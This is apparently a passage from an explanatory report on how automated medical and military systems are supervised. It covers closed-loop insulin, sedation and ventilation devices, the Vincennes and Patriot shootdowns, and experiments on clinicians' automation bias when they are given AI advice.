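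A larger trial should help with this. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, a protocol published in 2026, describes a planned 26-week trial in which 244 adults with type 2 diabetes will be randomised to either a fully closed loop or standard insulin therapy with a continuous glucose sensor.

### A sedation machine that did not sell

SEDASYS infused propofol, a sedative that can stop a patient's breathing if the dose is too high. It monitored the patient during the examination and reduced or stopped the infusion at signs of over-sedation. Its maker, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, wanted doctors and nurses without training in general anaesthesia to be able to use it. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 per procedure with the machine and $2,000 without it.

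An FDA advisory panel supported approving Sedasys on condition that a three-person team was present, as The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod* reported. The agency still rejected the application in 2010, and the company appealed, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. The American Society of Anesthesiologists welcomed the rejection. Its objections included a lack of safety data, limits in how the device measured oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and the device's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

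The FDA approved SEDASYS in May 2013 only for minimal to moderate sedation of relatively healthy adults during colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract (Today's Medical Developments, 2013). The agency also required post-approval studies to monitor how users responded to the machine's alarms, according to Innolitics' copy of the regulatory record, *SEDASYS COMPUTER-ASSISTED PERSONALIZED SEDATION SYSTEM*.

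The company withdrew the machine in March 2016, and accounts of the reason differ. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on other devices, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Engadget blamed poor sales. *Case study*, by the US government statistics agency NCSES, attributed the lack of demand to anaesthesiologists' opposition and to the small number of procedures doctors could use the machine for. SEDASYS had also been recalled in 2015, in the FDA's most serious class of recall. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists the cause as disinfecting methods that damaged the control unit's plastic.

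None of these explanations involves a wrong dose, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether automated sedation was safe. It does illustrate a commercial difficulty, because the narrow approval that excluded the riskiest patients also shrank the machine's market. And if a patient did become unconscious, someone in the room had to keep her breathing, a skill that anaesthesia professionals have and that the machine was supposed to make unnecessary.

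### Ventilators that adjust themselves

INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automatic mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, makes the kind of adjustment that the LDS program could only recommend. A clinician sets target ranges for the oxygen in the patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in her exhaled breath. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* describes how the ventilator then adjusts the size and rate of her breaths, the pressure in her lungs and the oxygen supply, breath by breath. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute takes 1,320 breaths an hour, so nobody could approve each adjustment, but the clinician can change the settings at any time.

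The latest large trial, ACTiVE, compared this mode with conventional ventilation in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the results for 1,201 patients. The main measure was how many of 28 days a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with the closed loop and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that was not significant. Fewer closed-loop patients had severely low oxygen or needed rescue treatment, but these differences were no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

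The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on a website that reviews intensive care trials, somewhat overstates the evidence in concluding that the trial establishes the safety of closed-loop ventilation. The investigators designed the trial to test whether the closed loop was better, and failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Deaths within 28 days were similar, at 37.2% with the loop and 36.5% without it. Survivors spent an average of 0.7 days longer on the ventilator with the loop, with a margin of error from about zero to 1.4 days.

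The appraisal also notes that patients in the comparison group received expert care under strict protocols from clinicians with an interest in ventilation research, so the closed loop might compare better with ordinary care in a hospital with fewer specialists. It might also save staff time, which would be worthwhile even if patient outcomes were the same, but that needs further research.

### What has to be in place before closing a loop

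These cases suggest that a closed loop needs a measurable target, fast feedback, limits on what the machine can do, a safe state for when it fails, and an alarm that someone can answer. Most of these also appear in the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a set of recommendations for device makers, who can propose another approach.

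Glucose and blood oxygen suit closed-loop control because a sensor can track them as treatment changes, but the sensor often measures a substitute for the target. A finger clip, for example, estimates the oxygen in the arteries, and the FDA asks manufacturers to establish how accurate the estimate is in the patients who will use the device. Depth of sedation is harder to capture in one number, and other drugs or electrical equipment in the operating room can disturb the signal.

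Limits on the machine's actions reduce the harm when a reading is wrong. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol for the same ventilator mode, limits the automatic controller to pressures between 5 and 12 centimetres of water and oxygen levels between 30% and 100%. If the sensor wrongly shows plenty of oxygen, the ventilator still cannot deliver less than 30%, which is more than the 21% in ordinary air.

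A device also needs a fallback mode for when it detects a fault. In one example from the guidance, a drug pump that loses its sensor continues at a preset rate and notifies the user. The preset rate has to be safe for as long as it takes someone to respond. In the dialysis trial, the only severe episode of low glucose during closed-loop treatment happened while the algorithm was not running, so testing the algorithm alone would have missed it.

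Alarms can also miss a patient's decline when the device is compensating for it. If a patient is bleeding internally, for example, a pump may keep her blood pressure normal by raising the dose of a drug. The monitor's alarm stays silent, and she may be very ill by the time the pump reaches its maximum dose. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show how much drug it has been delivering and warn the user when it approaches its limit.

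The guidance lists operator failures that makers should consider as hazards: automation bias, complacency, reduced awareness of the patient's condition and loss of skill. If the instructions tell the user to recognise a dangerous situation and step in, the maker should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The guidance also suggests that trainees experience automation failures in practice sessions and that devices log how often clinicians intervene.

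### Could a closed loop be safer than an unchecked adviser?

Makers of closed-loop devices have to plan for times when nobody is watching, whereas makers of advisory software can rely on the doctor's approval, as the FDA's 1989 draft exemption did. If the doctor approves everything, the software's errors still reach the patient, perhaps without the dose limits and fallback modes that a closed-loop device would have had.

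The LDS figures allow a rough comparison. Closing the loop without changing the system would have been a mistake, because staff stopped about 52 of the 72 incorrect instructions in every 1,000. But bad data caused about 42 of the 72. If direct connections to the monitors had eliminated all of those errors, a closed loop would have carried out about 30 incorrect instructions. The advisory system, even with attentive staff, produced about 43 departures from the protocol, because staff followed 20 incorrect instructions and refused 23 correct ones.

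This estimate is too favorable to the closed loop. Some of the 23 refusals were probably good medical decisions, and a direct connection would still pick up the brief drop in oxygen when a nurse turns a patient. Better data would also reduce the advisory system's total, to about 32. The two designs would then be nearly equal if staff were attentive. If staff approved everything, the advisory system would carry out the same 30 incorrect instructions as the closed loop and take longer to carry out the correct ones.

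The argument is much weaker for decisions without fast feedback. An insulin pump that delivers slightly too much gets a new glucose reading a few minutes later and can reduce the next dose. A program that recommends sending a patient home may get no more information about her until she returns to the emergency department.

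## How have air-defence crews used their power to override?

In the best-documented mistaken shootdowns, people had the authority to stop the attack but did not use it. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes acted on spoken reports that contradicted the ship's correct sensor data, and shot down an airliner with 290 people aboard. In 2003, by contrast, crews operating Patriot, a US Army missile system, acted on their computers' mistaken classifications and shot down a British jet and an American one.

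### From detection to launch

An air-defence radar measures an object's position, altitude and speed. To find out whether the object is friendly, the system sends a coded radio signal and checks for a reply from the aircraft's transponder, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but transponders break, so a missing reply is poor evidence that it is hostile. Patriot's computer also compares the object's flight with stored criteria and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The crew adds outside information, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and applies its rules for opening fire.

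*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for launching Patriot missiles. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) matches these modes to management by consent and management by exception, respectively. The U.S. Army's field manual lists a separate choice between automatic and manual identification, so a crew can approve every shot while the computer still identifies the targets.

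The main argument for the automatic mode is that crews have little time to decide. The MIT lecture gives flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, and the crew gets only part of that. Suppose a missile approaches at 1.5 kilometres a second, the radar detects it 100 kilometres away, and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the interception point 25 kilometres away. The missile travels the 75 kilometres to that point in 50 seconds, which leaves the crew 30 seconds to decide. If six missiles arrive together, the crew has five seconds for each.

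Suppose an air-defence system identifies six incoming missiles and the crew has five seconds to respond. Under management by consent, the system fires only at targets the crew approves, so any missile the crew doesn't get to in time gets through. Under management by exception, the system fires at all six unless the crew intervenes, but the crew has the same five seconds to notice that one of them is actually a friendly aircraft.

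### The Vincennes and Flight 655

Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, linked the ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner flew towards the ship for about seven minutes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed those minutes from Aegis's data tapes and the crew's testimony for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

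As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. He then used a device that interrogates transponders in a chosen area. He had to adjust it by hand to follow a moving aircraft, but he left it pointing near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The device displayed a reply in Mode II, a military channel, with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the atmosphere that day was carrying radio signals unusually far. The sailor reported a possible F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the ship's large display.

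The tapes allow a comparison between the data in Aegis and what crew members reported or remembered.

| | Data in Aegis | Crew's account |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Height around launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Path | Inside the air corridor, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Veering into an attack |

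The most damaging error was probably about the aircraft's height. The large displays could not show height, so the crew had to read numbers on a smaller console screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began announcing over the internal voice circuit that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had confused height with distance or had read out distances that others took for heights.

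The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking his own screen. He testified that he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues. Captain Rogers was following the gunboats on his display and relied on the adviser for the air picture. Rogers refused once, when the adviser wanted to fire at the aircraft from 20 miles away, because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. An officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Rogers turned the firing key when the aircraft was about ten miles away, about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of it.

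The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. The ship's captain judged that it was not a threat because of its course, its lack of radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew took it for a flight carrying pilgrims. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for the ship.

The crew's account might have gone uncorrected without the tapes. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor.

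### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Aegis had not identified the aircraft for the crew before the shootdown. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which remained a matter for human judgement. The radar operators couldn't even tell how big an aircraft was, and the large display showed the label "F-14" because a crew member had put it there. The investigation therefore does not support the account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which treats the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output.

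The sensor data were accurate and consistent with an airliner, but the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14. The data did not prove that it was civilian, because military aircraft can also reply in Mode III, and Iranian ones had done so. Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if the system's data had been his only source. Crowe was more doubtful, arguing that even without the F-14 report, the crew would have seen an unidentified aircraft flying from a partly military airfield towards a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal.

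Recent experience also suggested, wrongly, that the aircraft was military. Of the 150 challenges US ships in the area had issued to aircraft in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. The lack of reply to the warnings was weak evidence of hostility, because the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for and the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency.

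The remedy depends on whether officers rejected the computer's advice or did not look at its data. Telling officers to trust the computer more would have done little for an adviser who never consulted his screen. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large displays and making the transponder device follow the selected aircraft. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

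### Patriot in 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The system interrogated the jet's transponder but got no reply. Because the jet met all the classification criteria, the crew fired a missile in self-defence, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence concluded that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement.

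Both the rules and the software contributed to the error. In a ministerial statement to the British parliament, Caplin (2004) listed a failure of the Tornado's IFF, overly broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal (2004) also names training and firing doctrine as factors, and reports that the battery was operating on its own because of its communications equipment, which would have made outside checks harder. A crew that believes a missile is flying at its radar also has a strong reason to fire without waiting for such checks.

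The battery's mode is less clear. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, while the MIT lecture says only that the shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. Either way, the crew did not overrule the classification.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. This seems to have restored management by consent only as long as everyone understood that readying a launcher now meant giving permission to fire.

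The arrangement failed when radar interference produced a ballistic missile track where there was no missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed target, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. Hawley doubts that the crew knew it had engaged an aircraft. The tactical director had either not known or forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so he consented to the launch without intending to.

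Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. They also shot down two friendly jets, which made up two of 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, called Patriot a "substantial success" in the war but found that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. Identification systems had performed poorly, and the military could not combine Patriot's data with other sensors' data. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as saying that the problem was "not exactly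 a surprise" and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed it.

### Why supervising Patriot was so hard

Hawley's explanation starts with the logic of the automatic mode, which an engineer at the contractor told him came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly jets fly that high, and commanders in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, drones and cruise missiles, where objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning that they work badly in unusual or ambiguous cases. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking over completely.

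The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for step-by-step approval. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. Hawley argues that this confidence became complacency and then unwarranted trust. The Army reduced crews' experience and training, although a more complex system needed more of both.

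With automation, an operator who used to run each engagement watches the computer do it and has to stay vigilant. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening and decide whether to overrule the computer. These tasks require a deep understanding of how the system reaches its answers, but operators get little practice in applying that understanding during routine monitoring, and Army training relied on rote drills.

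Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. US rules required "positive human control", but in his experience officials treated having a person at the console as enough. He also doubts that even good training can make people reliable supervisors of such systems.

His warning deserves weight because he wrote the first version of it in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns. The two incidents support the claim about trust better than the claim about vigilance. The crew that shot down the Tornado received no transponder signal from it, and the aircraft did meet the criteria, so an alert and skilful crew might also have fired. The F/A-18 was shot down because of a misunderstanding about the mode, which was more a failure of knowledge than of attention. Two cases are also too few to show how often better crews would have caught such errors.

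### Which error is the human there to prevent?

An order to trust the instruments might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the crew that shot down the Tornado more likely to fire. An order to rely on their own judgement could have protected the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew was already doing that. A requirement to keep a human in the loop is compatible with both orders, because it gives a person authority over the launch without specifying what evidence should make that person refuse.

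It also leaves open whether the person should worry more about firing by mistake or failing to fire when they should. In 1987 Iraq's air force attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the US military then told its commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision. A rule that reduces one of these errors will tend to increase the other, unless crews also get better information or more time.

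Better information depends largely on designers. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. This fits several details of the two cases, such as the missing height display and the overly wide missile criteria. Hawley similarly complains that in military procurement, serious testing with users tends to come when the design is nearly finished and there is no money or time to change it. Design is not the whole explanation, though, because the correct height was on a screen directly in front of the Vincennes captain's adviser.

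### What changed, and the case for automatic defence

Immediately after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. The danger did not become apparent because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

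The Army's most important change, in his view, was to accept that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft also improved. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported that the Army was fielding a new IFF interrogator for Patriot.

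By 2017, the Army had not made many of the changes Hawley considered essential. It had not substantially lengthened training or adopted the new training methods that specialists recommended. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

Hawley nevertheless supports highly automatic defence against a large missile attack. Operators who insist on approving every shot, or who interrupt the system too often because they distrust it, could be overwhelmed and let missiles through. If a slower procedure in 2003 had saved both jets but let one of the nine missiles land, its value would have depended on what that missile hit. With 50 missiles in the air and no friendly aircraft nearby, requiring crews to approve each launch would offer almost no protection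 and could lead to many deaths. The same requirement might be worth the delay in crowded airspace with one doubtful track, provided that the crew can find out what the track is.

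## How often do clinicians catch wrong advice?

Clinicians regularly accept wrong advice from computers, but the rate depends heavily on the task and on how researchers count it. In one mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating in fewer than half of the cases where the computer's suggestion was wrong. In a pathology experiment, participants abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in about 7% of all assessments. Most of the evidence comes from test cases rather than patients, and in several experiments the advice was wrong far more often than it would be from a system in clinical use.

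### A flight simulator and two reviews

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding, and the other half had only the instruments. The researchers told both groups that the gauges were always right and warned those with the aid that it could be wrong. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

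Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with an aid followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time. They also missed 41% of the events that the aid did not flag, compared with 3% for students without an aid.

The aid still improved the overall result. According to Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on the research for NASA, aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, and unaided students to 83.7. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If the students' behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five.

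The students followed the aid even though they thought it was fallible. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Aviation Today describes similar behaviour by professional pilots in another simulation. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

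Medical papers often repeat that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits this figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but it comes from earlier work by Kate Goddard, who co-wrote a review of automation bias (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012). Goddard's doctoral thesis contains the calculation, which pools four studies. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity, and in the fourth, nurses checked drug orders.

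Clinicians who saw wrong computer output made the matching error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who didn't see it. The estimated relative increase was 26%, with a margin of error from 11% to 44%, which amounts to roughly 12 extra errors per 100 decisions. The cases were difficult, and clinicians often got them wrong even without computer advice.

Goddard considered "negative consultations" a clearer measure. In these, a clinician has the right answer, sees the computer's advice, and changes to a wrong one. Four studies found this in 6% to 11% of cases. In the study with the lowest rate, clinicians also used the advice to correct a wrong diagnosis in 12% of cases, so their accuracy improved overall.

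In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the computer's answer was hard to check. They therefore questioned a common view that the bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. They also warned that few studies had tested whether the effect was statistically significant against a control group.

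### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group of radiologists rated correctly.

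| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table has no column for radiologists working alone, so some of each fall may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped rather than how much the wrong ones harmed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, because frequent errors also give radiologists a reason to be suspicious.

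A computer can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large, and the study compares the same readers with and without AI, which the mammography table does not.

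### Pathologists who met the computer halfway

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells. Each participant assessed 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate on the screen.

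The researchers used a working AI model's own errors rather than planting them. They had trained the model on one collection of images and then applied it to images from three. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one type of DNA sequencing needs at least that share. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the participant moved their estimate across the threshold to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (7% of the 560 assessments) replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

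Even so, the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, participants' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The two results are compatible. Suppose the true value is 30%, a pathologist first says 50%, the AI says 20%, and she settles on 24%. Her error has fallen from 20 points to 6, but her estimate is now on the wrong side of the threshold.

The 7% probably understates how readily participants gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. If, for example, the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong in 150 of them, the rate would be 38 of 150, or 25%. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the advice, though, because a person may judge the same image differently two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI.

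The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. A simple measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Using a statistical model of all the assessments, Rosbach and colleagues estimated weights of about 0.44 for the AI's estimate and about 0.55 for the participant's own.

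Averaging two estimates is reasonable if they are independent and about equally good. But participants still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less. The question "did the clinician catch the error?" doesn't describe this behaviour well, because someone who averages their own estimate with a bad one removes only part of the error.

### Doctors trained in AI and given flawed advice

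*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of doctors whose training might have made them harder to mislead. The trial tested whether they were still vulnerable when they could choose whether to consult the model. According to Sánchez, it included 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases. One group could consult error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, and the other could consult suggestions that contained clinically significant errors, inserted by the researchers, in three of the cases. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the reviewers who scored the answers did not know which group a doctor was in.

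Patel reports in a newsletter that the group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Patel gives the reduction as 14 percentage points, but the difference between the two scores is 11.6, so the larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment. If the scores are averages over all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the doctors with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three.

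The comparison group received good advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. The course did not prevent the errors. It may have reduced them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Doctors may be just as vulnerable to bad advice from a colleague as from an AI system. Sánchez cites an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert. The wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in rejecting advice when the answer is uncertain.

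### Errors that reached patients

There is less evidence from ordinary care. All the experiments on automation bias that Sánchez reviews used test cases. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the error led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots.

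The clinicians caught roughly three quarters of these errors, which is better than the very experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment. They may have done better because they could check the ECG trace. The study included only cases in which the computer was wrong, so it doesn't show how often patients in general came to harm.

A clinician can notice a discrepancy and still make the wrong choice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a mix-up between Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem as the correct drug in the ordering system. A nurse later saw that the display on the drug cabinet did not match a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, but she trusted the display.

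### What makes an error harder to catch

Evidence that time pressure makes clinicians miss wrong advice is mixed. Participants in the pathology experiment had only ten seconds for half of the assessments. Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 assessments in each condition. Participants relied more on the AI when they were hurried, giving it an average weight of 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a related measure. The harmful changes also left their estimates further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. That difference is tentative because there were only 19 such changes in each condition.

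Earlier experiments outside medicine also had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. A person in a hurry may accept the machine's answer to save time, or skip it because reading and checking it takes time. A ten-second countdown also differs from the usual pressure on pathologists, who have a long queue of cases and can choose which ones to give more attention.

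Professional experience usually helps. More experienced participants relied less on the AI in the pathology study, as did the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study. But Goddard also found a study in which experience with a particular automated system made people monitor it less carefully. A radiologist learns what a cancer looks like by reading mammograms for years, but using the same software for months mostly teaches her that it is usually right, and people check a reliable system less carefully.

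*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is apparently strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Accepting this advice also saves the most work, because a doctor who agrees has nothing further to investigate.

Some errors are easier to recognise than others. Goddard describes a study of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, in which readers showed no automation bias. The software's false alarms looked different from the mistakes people make, so readers could dismiss them easily. A wrong diagnosis from a language model may come with a plausible argument, and checking it can take as much thought as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests this difference explains why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but notes that nobody has tested the explanation directly.

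A clinician's confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. Participants in the pathology study were more confident when they had the AI's estimate, and they relied on it most when they felt most confident. Asking them to double-check only the answers they were unsure about would have missed many of the cases where the AI had influenced them.

### Good advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians also ignore advice that would have helped. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases with either conventional resources alone or GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

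Access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, even though it was better at diagnosis than they were. They may have asked it poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not determine why. GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors may respond differently to a newer one.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from many fields that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Adding the AI tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to worsen results when the AI was better.

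This pattern makes sense if people who are better at a task are also better at judging advice about it. Specialists who outperform the machine can often recognise its errors, while people who perform worse than the machine will override it at the wrong times. The average covers very different tasks, though, so it does not establish what will happen in any particular clinic.

Large medical trials show that doctors using AI can do better than current practice. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. The trial supports using AI in this way, but it didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists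 contributed.

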